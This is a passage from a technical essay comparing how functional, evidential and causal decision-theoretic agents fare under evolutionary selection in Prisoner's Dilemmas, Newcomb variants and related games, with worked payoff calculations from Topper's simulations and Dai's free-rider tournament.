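We leave out the reciprocal type for now and assume that a conditional cooperator gives up 0.1 units of payoff per meeting to learn the other player's type. Unconditional cooperators and causal agents avoid this loss because they act the same way whoever they meet.

Among conditional cooperators, an unconditional cooperator earns 7 while the others earn 6.9, so the unconditional type spreads. A causal agent who enters earns 4 + 6u, where u is the unconditional share. Once u passes 49%, this is more than the average, and causal agents spread too. They reduce the earnings of unconditional cooperators more than those of conditional ones, so conditional cooperators earn more than unconditional ones again when causal agents exceed 3.3% of the population. If enough conditional cooperators are left, they recover and reduce the causal agents' share, and the cycle repeats.

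The population swings more widely with each cycle. Eventually causal agents arrive when conditional cooperators are scarce, and the causal agents take over. A conditional cooperator then loses 0.1 per meeting and finds almost nobody to cooperate with, so her type shrinks unless its share is above 3.3%. It can return through luck or clustering, and a cluster is enough here if its members have one in thirty of their meetings with each other.

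### Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak's finite population

The best-known study of this cycle, *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005), compares three strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always defect, always cooperate, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat had won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments (*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, 2010).

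Repetition limits what the result can show about Gauthier's theory. Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's moves, not to their disposition. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a causal agent who faces tit-for-tat will cooperate for ordinary selfish reasons if the probability of another round is at least two thirds, because defecting now causes retaliation later. The study therefore bears on how conditional cooperation rises and falls, but leaves open whether constraint is advantageous in a single meeting.

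In the model, tit-for-tat has a slightly reduced payoff because of its complexity, and agents occasionally mutate to either of the other strategies with equal probability. "Always defect" is the only strict equilibrium, meaning that a lone deviator among defectors does worse. Even so, the population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Imhof and colleagues found that the population's time average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

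A small example shows how this can happen. In it, 100 agents play long matches with Axelrod's payoffs and are scored by their average payoff per round. Each agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other agent and copies that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the other's payoff minus its own. Agents switch to a random strategy so rarely that copying either spreads the new strategy to everyone or eliminates it before the next switch.

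If tit-for-tat costs 0.01 per round, a lone defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators 87% of the time. A lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors about 10% of the time, since he loses only 0.01 and a second copy is enough to put the pair ahead. But a lone unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population only 1.6% of the time, because her lead is so small that she usually dies out by chance. The population therefore spends most of its time in the state that is hardest to leave:

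| Cost of tit-for-tat per round | Time at always defect | Time at tit-for-tat | Time at always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 85% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 34% | 4% |

A larger payoff penalty for tit-for-tat matters mainly because it speeds up the move to unconditional cooperation. Mistakes also increase the penalty, since one accidental defection can lock two tit-for-tat players into retaliation.

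### The same cycle in an infinite population

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) analyses the three strategies in a population so large that chance plays no part. If playing tit-for-tat carries no payoff penalty, almost every starting point leads to a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation with no defectors. If it carries any penalty at all, defectors take over. With any three types, the plain replicator equation cannot produce a stable cycle, meaning one to which the population returns after a disturbance.

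Mutation makes a stable cycle possible. Toupo and colleagues test the six one-way mutation paths one at a time. In one, for example, tit-for-tat players turn into unconditional cooperators at a fixed rate. Each path produces a stable cycle for some combinations of mutation rate and cost, always in the order that Imhof and colleagues saw.

Mutation from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation can rescue cooperation, which is surprising because it steadily supplies defectors with players to exploit. Depending on the mutation rate and the cost, defectors remain in control, or the population can settle into a stable cycle or a stable mixture of all three strategies. The cycle and the mixture each exist alongside the all-defector state, so the starting shares of the strategies determine whether the population reaches them.

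In a finite population, the last two outcomes are harder to tell apart, because random births and deaths keep pushing the strategies' shares away from equilibrium. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* analyses how this noise can sustain regular swings between cooperation and defection where the noise-free equations predict a steady mixture.

### An exploiter closes the gap

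The cycle needs unconditional cooperators to spread among conditional ones, but they cannot spread among Danielson's reciprocal cooperators. In the single meeting, if reciprocal cooperators also lose 0.1 for reading others, they earn 6.9 among themselves. An unconditional cooperator who enters earns 1 and a causal agent earns 4, so neither can invade.

Conditional cooperators can still drift in, because they earn the same 6.9. If drift takes the reciprocal share below 1.7%, unconditional cooperators begin to spread. Reciprocal cooperators then exploit them, so the reciprocal share recovers and the unconditional cooperators decline. Causal agents can spread only if the reciprocal type has vanished.

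This depends on how much the extra discernment reduces payoffs. A reciprocal cooperator has to know both whether the other player will cooperate and whether she would still cooperate if it defected. If finding this out reduces payoffs more than ordinary checking does, conditional cooperators displace reciprocal ones, unconditional cooperators displace conditional ones, and reciprocal cooperators return by exploiting the unconditional ones. This cycle also widens until nearly everybody cooperates unconditionally. Causal agents then do slightly better than reciprocal cooperators, because they exploit the same unconditional cooperators without losing any payoff to identify them.

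Repeated games have a strategy with a similar effect, called win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread by drift. If one of two win-stay players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The strategy is weak against a constant defector, because it alternates between cooperating and defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector averages 3 per round, the same as win-stay players earn from each other.

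Whether the population cycles thus depends on which strategies the modeller includes. *Anything Goes* reaches the same conclusion about responders in the ultimatum game. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing strategies, the first of which is that the set should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent. A model that reduces tit-for-tat's payoff for its complexity and leaves out every strategy that exploits naive players meets neither condition.

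### Paying for an agreement before play

Agents who cannot read each other may be able to make a binding agreement instead. Agreements promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they are enforced strongly enough and the benefits of cooperation justify the cost of arranging them, according to earlier work summarised in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020).

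The shared payoffs turn this into numbers. A proposer offers an agreement to cooperate and pays ε to arrange it if the other player accepts. Anyone who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation of δ. If the other player refuses, the proposer pays nothing and defects. When two proposers meet, one of them pays, so each earns 7 − ε/2 on average. Three rival types earn 4 among themselves and do as follows against proposers:

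| Rival | Rival's behaviour | Proposer earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | Refuses and defects | 4 | 4 |
| Fake committer | Accepts and defects | 1 − ε + δ | 10 − δ |
| Free rider | Honours agreements but never proposes one | 7 − ε | 7 |

Proposers take over from refusers if ε is below 6. Proposers take over from fake committers if δ is above 3 + ε, and fake committers take over from proposers if δ is below 3 + ε/2. If δ is between those values, the outcome depends on the starting shares.

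Free riders are harder to remove than fake committers. They let others bear the cost, so they can always invade a population of proposers. If ε is below 3, proposers can also invade free riders, and the two types settle into a stable mixture with a proposer share of (3 − ε)/(3 − ε/2). At ε = 1 that share is 80%, and everyone earns 6.4. At ε = 2 it is 50%, and everyone earns 5.5. Fake committers cannot enter either mixture if δ is above 3, the gain from betraying a cooperator.

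In a finite population with rare switches, like the 100 agents above, one type is more likely to replace another than to be replaced by it if it earns more when the two are equally common. By that test, proposers have the advantage over free riders if ε is below 2, and over fake committers if δ is above 3 + 3ε/4.

Free riders have an advantage because the proposer alone pays for the agreement, and an agreement can remove that advantage by dividing the cost. Ogbo and colleagues model this in a game between two firms that choose between a high-benefit and a low-benefit technology and do better if they choose differently. Neither wants the low-benefit one, so the agreement includes a side payment. If the high choice earns b, the low choice earns c and proposing costs ε, a high-choosing proposer pays the other firm (b − c − ε)/2, and both end up with (b + c − ε)/2.

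If b is 5, c is 1 and ε is 1, the side payment is 1.5 and each firm gets 2.5. Without an agreement, both would choose the high-benefit technology and get 2. A firm that accepts agreements but never proposes any earns no more with a proposer than two proposers earn with each other, and it earns less when it meets another firm like itself. Ogbo and colleagues find that in larger groups, prior agreements matter most when the best outcome needs diverse choices.

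Side payments let firms cheat in a new way, by taking the high-benefit technology and keeping the money. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, model a third party that arranges the agreements and has a limited budget per head. It can reward firms for joining, reward those that comply, or punish those that don't. They simulate 100 firms with eight strategies in two markets. In the first, b is 5 and c is 1. In the second, b is 2.

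Rewards produced more coordination than punishments at every budget, with the largest difference when money was short. A reward for compliance raises compliant firms' payoffs above those of both cheats and firms that never signed, whereas a punishment only lowers the payoffs of cheats, who can avoid it by not signing. Some budgets fail because of how much a firm can gain by cheating. A firm that withholds the side payment from a compliant partner gains 2 in the first market and 0.5 in the second. With a budget of 1, coordination stayed low in the first market however the third party divided the money, and it fell almost to zero when most of the money went to rewarding firms for joining.

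## Topper's simulation of functional and causal agents

Gauthier's constrained maximisers could prosper only if they recognised their own kind often enough. Topper (2020, revised April 2021) simulated functional agents in the same position. In each generation, a population of 10,000 agents pairs off at random, and each agent earns a payoff from one game. Types that earn more then gain share through a turnover of 1% of the population (about 100 agents), and a further 0.1% (about 10 agents) mutate into another type.

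Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. This falls between the two cases in the first section, where opponents either always recognised a type or never did.

### The first generation

In the first game, functional agents, causal agents and unconditional cooperators play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. In the first generation, functional agents average 6.8, causal agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1.

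These figures follow if the three types start equally common and a wrong signal points to each of the other two types equally often. Causal agents always defect. Functional agents cooperate when the signal reads "functional" and defect otherwise, so they cooperate with each other 90% of the time and with each other type 5% of the time. With these payoffs, an agent who cooperates with probability a against one who cooperates with probability b earns 4 − 3a + 6b. This gives the following table (payoffs to the row type):

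| | against functional | against causal | against unconditional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 6.7 | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.8 |
| Causal | 4.3 | 4 | 10 | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.1 |

Functional agents earn 2.4 more than causal agents when they meet a functional agent. They earn 0.15 less when they meet anyone else, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Unconditional cooperators earn 3 less than causal agents against every opponent and soon disappear. The functional agents then compete only with causal agents and take over the population.

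### Why the functional agents change their policy

A functional agent does not always cooperate when it sees a functional signal. If only 100 of the 10,000 agents are functional, about 90 of them give off the signal, but so do 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 agents. Only about 15% of the signals are then genuine, so cooperating would mostly reward defectors.

Let P be the chance that a functional signal is genuine. If it is, the opponent follows the same procedure but cooperates only if it also received a functional signal, which happens 90% of the time. Unconditional cooperators add the same amount to both options, so they can be left out. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1 + 6 × 0.9 × P, and defecting has one of 4. The functional agent therefore cooperates when P is above five ninths, which requires functional agents to be at least 6.5% of the population. Below that share it defects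 against everybody, as a causal agent does.

The functional agents' entries in the payoff table therefore change with their share of the population, as they did in the first section when types were hidden.

### Weaker signals, other payoffs and a causal majority

When Topper weakens the signal, the outcome changes near 65% accuracy because of the functional agents' rule. At equal starting shares, they cooperate only if the signal is at least 71% accurate. If it is slightly weaker, everyone except the unconditional cooperators defects at first. The unconditional cooperators die out, which raises the functional share from one third to one half, so a signal that an opponent is functional is more likely to be right. At 65% accuracy, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 4.07, compared with 4 for defecting, so the functional agents start to cooperate and spread. Below 64%, they never start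 cooperating, both remaining types earn 4, and mutation keeps their shares roughly even.

Topper also runs the game with random payoffs, which tests whether the functional agents' success depends on payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. With those payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 3 and the other player gains 6. If the gain were four times the loss instead of twice, functional agents with a 90% accurate signal would start to cooperate when their share reached 2%. If it were only 1.2 times the loss, their share would have to reach 41%.

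A causal majority matters for the same reason. If functional agents start below 6.5%, they defect too, so selection favors neither type and mutation has to bring them up to the threshold. This takes about 130 generations if half of the ten mutants in each generation become functional. Without mutation, the shares could change only by neutral drift, and a single functional agent's descendants would have about one chance in 650 of reaching 6.5% before dying out. Just past the threshold, the functional agents' lead over causal agents is only about 0.02, but it grows with their share.

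Functional agents win from a causal majority partly because mutation in Topper's model keeps introducing more of them. Without mutation, the causal agents would usually remain the majority.

### Can functional agents do worse than causal ones?

Topper claims that functional agents can never do worse than causal ones. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum essay, argues more generally that functional decision theory beats or at least ties with causal decision theory almost everywhere. Topper's claim sounds plausible for a population, because a functional agent can always defect, as causal agents do, and so should cooperate only when it does better by cooperating.

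A small change to Topper's game gives a counterexample. Without the unconditional cooperators, there are two types and two possible signals. Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time and functional agents are 60% of the population. A functional signal is then correct 78% of the time, and a functional opponent has seen a functional signal 70% of the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1 + 6 × 0.7 × 0.78, or 4.27, so a functional agent that sees a functional signal cooperates. It does so whenever functional agents are more than about 52% of the population.

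The payoffs are now (to the row type):

| | against functional | against causal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Causal | 5.8 | 4 |

At a functional share of 60%, functional agents average 6.1 × 0.6 + 3.1 × 0.4 = 4.90. Causal agents average 5.8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 5.08. Functional agents do worse than causal agents until their share reaches 75%.

Cooperation raises the functional agents' payoff by 0.90 from the 4 they would get if they all defected. But it raises the causal agents' payoff by 1.08, because 30% of causal agents are mistaken for functional agents and receive cooperation without giving any. As with the hidden types in the first section, functional agents gain in absolute terms but lose relative to their rivals.

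Biologists know this problem from the evolution of altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that a group of altruists may do better than a selfish group, but a selfish member of the altruistic group does better still. Altruism can spread only if altruists are more likely than others to benefit from it.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, shows that cooperation has the higher fitness when R times the benefit exceeds the cost, where R is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. With a benefit of 6 and a cost of 3, R has to be above one half.

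The same accounting works here, although functional agents cooperate only some of the time, whereas each of Skyrms's types always performs the same act. At a functional share of 60%, functional agents receive cooperation in 42% of their meetings and causal agents in 18%. This difference of 24 percentage points gives functional agents an advantage of 0.24 × 6 = 1.44. To get it, they cooperate in 54% of their meetings, which lowers their payoff by 0.54 × 3 = 1.62. They therefore fall behind by 0.18, which matches the earlier averages.

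In this version, functional agents take over if they start above 75% of the population. Between 52% and 75%, they cooperate and lose share until they fall to 52%, where they stop cooperating and everyone earns 4. Below 52%, their share drifts. An agent that wanted its type to spread would refuse to cooperate until the type's share passed 75%, though at 60% this would lower its payoff by 0.90 per meeting.

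A more accurate signal narrows the gap:

| Accuracy of signal | Functional agents cooperate above | Functional agents earn more than causal ones above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | never |
| 70% | 52% | 75% |
| 80% | 29% | 33% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

Topper's game avoids the problem because it has a third signal. A causal agent whose signal is wrong looks functional only half the time, and otherwise looks like an unconditional cooperator, against whom functional agents defect. At 70% accuracy, 15% of causal agents pass for functional instead of 30%. Functional agents then earn more than causal agents when they make up more than 27% of the population, and they don't start cooperating until they make up 35%. The first threshold is below the second at any accuracy above one half, so the claim is true of Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma with his payoffs. But this depends on how errors are divided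 between the two wrong signals, which functional decision theory doesn't determine.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* restricts its claim to "fair" problems, in which others respond to what an agent does and have no access to its decision theory. This restriction is not enough to defend the general claim for populations. Topper's signal indicates an agent's type, and a functional agent responds to it whatever the opponent is about to do. If this makes the two-signal game unfair, then the Prisoner's Dilemma runs that functional agents win are unfair too.

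### Agents who would ignore the signal

Oddly, functional agents defect whenever the signal reads "causal", even if they know that the whole population is functional and the signal must therefore be wrong. With a 90% accurate signal, they earn 6.7 each instead of 7.

Each agent takes its signal as given when it chooses what to do. If an agent cooperates on seeing a functional signal, its copies do too, and this benefits the agent even in meetings where its own signal reads "causal". An agent that reasons only from the signal it has seen leaves this benefit out. An updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy before seeing any signal, would count it.

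In the two-signal game at 70% accuracy, an updateless functional agent would cooperate on functional signals once functional agents passed 30% of the population, instead of 52%. Above 70%, it would cooperate whatever the signal. When functional agents made up 80% of the population, it would earn 5.8 this way, compared with 5.5 if it kept using the signal.

This agent would also lose to causal agents whenever its share of the population is above 30%. Between 30% and 70%, causal agents gain more from its cooperation than it does. Above 70%, causal agents lead by 3 because they defect against agents that always cooperate. The agent gets more at each mixture than Topper's functional agent does, but its share still falls to 30%, where it stops cooperating.

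With a 90% accurate signal, updateless functional agents spread only up to a share of 90%. Above that, they ignore the signal and the causal agents recover, so the population hovers around 90% functional and 10% causal. Topper's functional agents take over completely at this accuracy because they keep acting on the signal even when it gives them almost no information. Their wasted defections keep causal newcomers out, as refusals kept out the 9-demanders in the bargaining game.

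### Transparent boxes

Topper also ran the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor works as in the original problem, but both boxes are clear, so the agent sees whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. A causal agent takes both boxes, since it can already see the money. A functional agent that sees the million takes only that box, because the predictor filled it based on the same decision procedure the agent is now using.

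With a 99% accurate predictor, functional agents again average about $990,000 and causal agents about $11,000. Each agent plays against the predictor alone, so these averages don't depend on the mix of agents in the population. Functional agents therefore spread from any starting share above zero, without needing mutation to carry them past a threshold. Causal agents can't free-ride on functional agents, because the predictor's reward goes only to the agent who earned it.

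The functional agent has to reason differently in the transparent game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it takes the signal as given. If it took the visible million as given, it would take both boxes. It does better by choosing as it would have wanted to choose before the boxes were filled, but this updateless reasoning would reduce its share in the two-signal game.

### The missing evidential agents

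None of these populations contains evidential agents. One commenter on *Found Paper*, a post by the gears to ascension (2023) about Topper's work, complained that Topper had compared functional agents only with an "obviously inferior" rival.

Adding an evidential type would probably have changed little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An evidential agent who receives the signal "evidential" treats its own choice as evidence of what a copy with the same signal will do. It therefore compares 1 + 6 × 0.9 × P with 4, as Topper's functional agents do, so evidential agents would start cooperating with each other at the same share. Neither theory settles whether evidential and functional agents in a mixed population would treat each other as similar.

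Skyrms gives a reason to expect evidential agents to do well under selection. He shows that when agents tend to meet others of their own type, a type's expected fitness weights each payoff by the probability of the partner's type given its own. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory, computes expected utility in the same way. The earlier result that an evidential agent cooperates when the other player makes the same choice with probability above three quarters is equivalent to Skyrms's condition that R exceed one half, because at that threshold R is three quarters minus one quarter. Selection depends on the actual correlation, but an agent's estimate of it can be wrong.

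Evidential agents would have fared badly with transparent boxes. Once such an agent sees the million, taking only one box no longer makes the million more likely, so it takes both, as a causal agent does. A reply to the complaint illustrates this with smaller sums. A clear box contains either $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. A predictor puts in $100 for agents who would leave $1 behind and $1 for agents who would take it, but does the reverse 1% of the time. Evidential agents always take what they see and average $1.99. Functional agents leave the $1 but take the $100, and average $99.

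The commenter objected that an agent who already sees $1 gains a dollar by taking it, and that an evidential agent who knew about the game beforehand would bind itself to leave the $1. On this view, the functional agent does better only if success is measured before the box comes into view. That is a fair objection to a ranking of acts. In a population model, though, the modeller chooses when to measure success by setting the payoff rule. Each type's share depends on what all its agents earn, whichever amount they saw, so functional agents would spread here unless the evidential ones had a chance to bind themselves.

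Another example in the thread, XOR blackmail, would produce only a small difference in losses between the two types, relative to the sums at stake. A truthful predictor learns whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She writes asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be good news about the house. Agents disposed to pay therefore get letters only when the house is sound. If one house in ten has termites, they lose $100,900 on average, while agents who refuse lose $100,000. Paying does not make termites any less common, so the extra $900 is wasted. Selection would remove the evidential agents, but slowly if other encounters had stakes comparable with the termite damage.

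### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the last of Topper's games, the whole population plays at once. Each player names a number, conventionally from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone expects everyone else to reason about this, they should all name 0. This is the only equilibrium, because if the average were any higher, each player would want to name a number below it.

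The population in this game settled near 78% functional and 22% causal agents. If mutation works as in the other runs, it turns about 7.8 functional agents causal each generation and about 2.2 causal agents functional. Selection must then replace the net loss of about 5.6 functional agents per generation to keep the mixture stable. Functional agents would therefore still have a slight advantage at 78%, though a far smaller one than in the other two games.

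The size of the functional agents' advantage depends on what the causal agents expect others to do, which causal decision theory does not specify. If the causal agents assume that everyone else will guess at random, with an average of 50, they name 33. Functional agents who know this can solve for the number that equals two thirds of the average, which is 16.7 when half the population is functional. In this case, functional agents win at every mixture and take over the population.

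If causal agents name 0 instead, functional agents can tie by also naming 0. Functional agents can win only if they make up more than three quarters of the population and agree, through their shared procedure, on a positive number. If they make up 78% and all name 30, the average is 23.4 and two thirds of it is 15.6, slightly closer to 30 than to 0. But causal agents who expected this could name a number near 18 and hit the target exactly. Functional agents can prevent such a reply only by naming 0, in which case everyone ties and selection stops.

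Functional agents take over under the first assumption and need a large majority to win under the second, while the third leads to neutral drift. Topper gives the causal agents only a simple model of how others will guess, and it is hard to tell how much the 78% figure depends on that choice. Causal agents who had learned the usual average from earlier generations would be harder to beat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Topper's causal agents needed no such model, because they defect whatever they expect others to do.

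## Cooperators who cannot shut out a free rider

Topper's functional agents spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they could tell from a signal, nine times in ten, what kind of agent they faced. Without a signal they must treat everyone alike, so a defector benefits from their cooperation without contributing. Wei Dai, who helped originate updateless decision theory, raised this problem in 2009 as a reason to doubt that a causal agent should want to become a functional one.

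### Ninety-nine against one

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) presents Dai's argument as a tournament. Ninety-nine functional agents and one causal agent play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other without knowing what kind of agent they are facing. Each functional agent reasons that if it defects, the other 98 will too, so it cooperates. The causal agent defects against everyone.

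With the usual payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, each functional agent earns 98 × 7 + 1, or 687, and the causal agent earns 99 × 10, or 990. If the functional agents had all defected, each would have earned 396. Cooperating therefore earns each of them 291 more, but the causal agent still finishes 303 ahead.

One common argument for functional decision theory is that an agent who could rewrite itself would choose to adopt it. The causal agent in this tournament would not, because all 100 agents would then be functional and it would earn 693, which is 297 less than it earns as a causal agent. Dai still counted the case among the open problems of decision theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023).

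One of Yudkowsky's two replies is to imagine an agent called LDT-Prime, which reasons functionally but runs a slightly different algorithm from the others, so it does not see its choice as linked to theirs. It would defect and earn as much as the causal agent, and it would also do well in Newcomb's problem, where causal agents do badly. So the advantage comes from being independent of the majority, which does not require causal reasoning.

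His other reply is that the tournament is unfair. Suppose a causal and a functional agent both see a $20 bill, and a powerful predictor has already bombed an orphanage if the functional agent's algorithm outputs "pick up the bill". The functional agent leaves it. The causal agent takes it, points out that the predictor has gone, and thinks the functional agent was foolish to refuse money that anyone could have taken. From the functional agent's point of view, the two faced different consequences for the same act. The tournament is unequal in the same way, because 98 opponents mirror the functional agent and none mirrors the causal one.

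Yudkowsky concedes that even the orphanage story technically refutes the claim that functional agents end up rich in a strictly larger class of fair problems, since a causal agent would call that problem fair. He also grants that the tournament looks like a natural situation in which a causal agent could earn more than a functional one.

Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on the page, did not see how the functional agents were losing, since they earn about twice what they would if they defected. They lose only if the aim is to outscore the causal agent, and then the game is rigged, because no fixed choice of theirs could do that. This is a good defence of the functional agents' reasoning, but relative scores do matter under replicator dynamics, where a type's share grows only if it earns more than the others on average.

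### Threatening the designer

In Dai's original version, a host has two functional programs and asks you to design a third. The host's programs read your program's code. The host then draws two of the three programs at random to play one Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling either one which opponent it has. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

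If you submit a causal program, each of the host's programs has an even chance of facing the host's other program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. Your program then gets 6, whereas a functional program would have got 5.

Yudkowsky asked at the time what would happen if the host's programs resolved to defect whenever the designer submitted a causal program. The designer would then expect 1 from a causal program and 5 from a functional one, and so would submit the functional one. If the threat works, the host's programs lose nothing by making it. If it fails, each of them gets 1 instead of an expected 2.5. Yudkowsky did not claim to know which side would prevail, because the designer might equally resolve to submit a causal program whatever the others threatened. He said that who "moves first" between agents that predict each other was an open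 problem.

Here a functional agent may act differently from an evidential one. An evidential agent that already knows a causal program is in the game treats that as settled and cooperates. A functional agent may consider whether the causal program is there only because somebody predicted that functional agents would cooperate with it.

Another participant in the discussion replied that causal agents might come from a process that ignores incentives, such as evolution or chance. The participant imagined two parallel universes, each with a large population of functional agents. In one, a functional child called Alice is born. In the other, a mutation makes a child called Bob causal. Both play many Prisoner's Dilemmas with neighbours who cannot tell which type they are. Bob gets 10 each time and Alice gets 7. The participant asked what would keep the number of agents like Bob small.

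### Falling to one half

In the first section's population of hidden types, evidential agents behave as the functional agents did if they take their own choice as conclusive evidence of what other evidential agents will choose and as no evidence of what causal agents will choose. They cooperate as long as they make up at least half the population.

While they cooperate, a causal agent earns 3 more than they do at every mixture. If x is the evidential share, then

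dx/dt = −3x(1 − x).

Unconditional cooperators lose share to causal agents at the same rate. Below one half, though, the evidential agents defect too, and their share drifts.

If each agent's number of offspring is proportional to its payoff, a causal share that starts at 1% passes one half in the twelfth generation. The average payoff falls from nearly 7 to 5.5 over that time, then drops to 4 as soon as cooperation stops. The causal agents lose 3 each in that last drop, while the evidential agents lose nothing because they were already earning only 4 at a share of one half. Bob's descendants therefore stop spreading only when there are no cooperators left to exploit.

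The floor of one half depends on the payoffs. If cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, evidential agents cooperate as long as their share is at least c/b. Until their share drops below that, causal agents earn c more than evidential agents. With the payoffs above, c is 3 and b is 6, so the floor is one half. With Dai's payoffs, c is 1 and b is 5, so cooperation lasts longer, but the evidential share falls to 20%.

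The floor also depends on how strongly the evidential agents' choices correlate. If each believes that its own cooperation raises the chance that another evidential agent cooperates by 80 percentage points instead of 100, then with the usual payoffs it cooperates only when the evidential share is at least 62.5%. Agents that believe their choices are less correlated keep a larger share of the population, because they stop cooperating with defectors sooner.

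Functional agents reach the same floor, unless they refuse to cooperate in order to deter defectors. Yudkowsky suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that they might all defect whenever the frequency of cooperators falls below a set minimum. If that minimum is 90%, a causal mutant's descendants spread until they are a tenth of the population, and then cooperation stops. Each functional agent then earns 4 per meeting instead of the 6.4 it would have earned by cooperating, and each causal agent earns 4 instead of 9.4.

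The functional agents now keep nine tenths of the population instead of half. But everybody earns 4, so refusing to cooperate stops the causal agents from gaining without reducing their number. In the bargaining game, when an agent refused a 9-demander, the refuser lost 1 and the demander lost 9, which drove demanders out once refusers were common. Refusing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves both sides with the same 4. When types are hidden, cooperation benefits both types equally but only the cooperators give anything up, so no policy lets functional agents earn more than causal ones. They protect their share best by never cooperating.

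A few functional agents among many causal ones also defect and earn 4, the same as the causal agents. Hidden functional agents can therefore spread in a causal population only by drift, while hidden causal agents can always invade a functional population that cooperates.

LDT-Prime behaves differently from a causal agent once it becomes common. Suppose a population contains functional agents and LDT-Prime agents, and each type treats its choice as linked only to the choices of its own type. With the usual payoffs, whichever type is in the majority cooperates and loses share to the other, so each stays near half the population and they earn about 5.5 on average. With Dai's payoffs, a rare LDT-Prime type gains share until it reaches 20%, then starts to cooperate as well. Everyone then earns 5, and both shares drift between 20% and 80%. Yudkowsky is right that one LDT-Prime agent does as well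 as one causal agent, but its descendants do less damage than a causal agent's because they stop defecting when they are numerous enough to benefit from cooperating with each other.

### Three players who can read each other

Recognising types solves the problem when two agents meet, because a functional agent can then cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else. In a larger group, one act may benefit both its own kind and free riders. *Decision theory paradox answer key* (2011) gives solutions to a puzzle of this sort.

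A powerful being called Omega repeatedly draws three agents at random from a population. It wipes their memories, shows each the source code of the other two, and privately asks each to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives an agent 2 children. Cooperating instead gives each of the other two agents 3 children. The children join the population with the same decision procedure as their parents, who do not return. Each agent cares only about how many children it has.

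Some agents always defect, as causal agents would here. Functional agents (the puzzle calls them TDT agents) defect when both other players are defectors, since they would otherwise have no children. With one functional agent and one defector, cooperating brings 3 children from the other functional agent, compared with 2 from defecting, so they cooperate. With two other functional agents, they compare 6 with 2 and cooperate again. The number of children is then:

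| The other two players | Functional agent has | Defector has |
|---|---|---|
| Two functional agents | 6 | 8 |
| One functional agent and one defector | 3 | 2 |
| Two defectors | 2 | 2 |

A defector who meets two functional agents does better than anyone. If functional agents have a share f, they average 2 + 2f + 2f² children and defectors average 2 + 6f². Functional agents therefore average 2f(1 − 2f) more children than defectors, a difference that is positive when f is below one half and negative when it is above. The population settles into a stable, even mixture in which both types average 3.5 children, compared with the 6 that functional agents would average alone.

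Changing the payoffs by one child can decide whether functional agents end up as 1% of the population or all of it. Suppose defecting brings 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201. A functional agent grouped with another functional agent and a defector still cooperates, because 201 is more than 200. The population then settles at 100 defectors for each functional agent, and everyone averages about 200 children when 402 were possible. If defecting instead brings 201 and cooperating gives 200, functional agents defect whenever a defector is present. They still cooperate in groups made up only of functional agents, so they take over.

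The puzzle adds a third type, the CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots. Otherwise it defects, so it has 8 children when it meets two functional agents, as a defector does. When CliqueBots make up a share z of the population, they average 4z² more children than defectors, because they cooperate when three of them meet. Without defectors, they also have more children than functional agents at every mixture. CliqueBots therefore take over from any starting share above zero, and at the end everyone has 6 children.

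CliqueBots may need luck to get started. When they are 1% of the population and functional agents are half of it, they average only about 0.0004 more children than either rival. In a finite population, chance would usually eliminate them before that advantage mattered. It is also not obvious that any particular clique would prevail, because CliqueBots with different passwords treat each other as enemies and the more common kind wins. Clique programs in tournaments likewise lose when too few of them enter.

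### Counting later descendants

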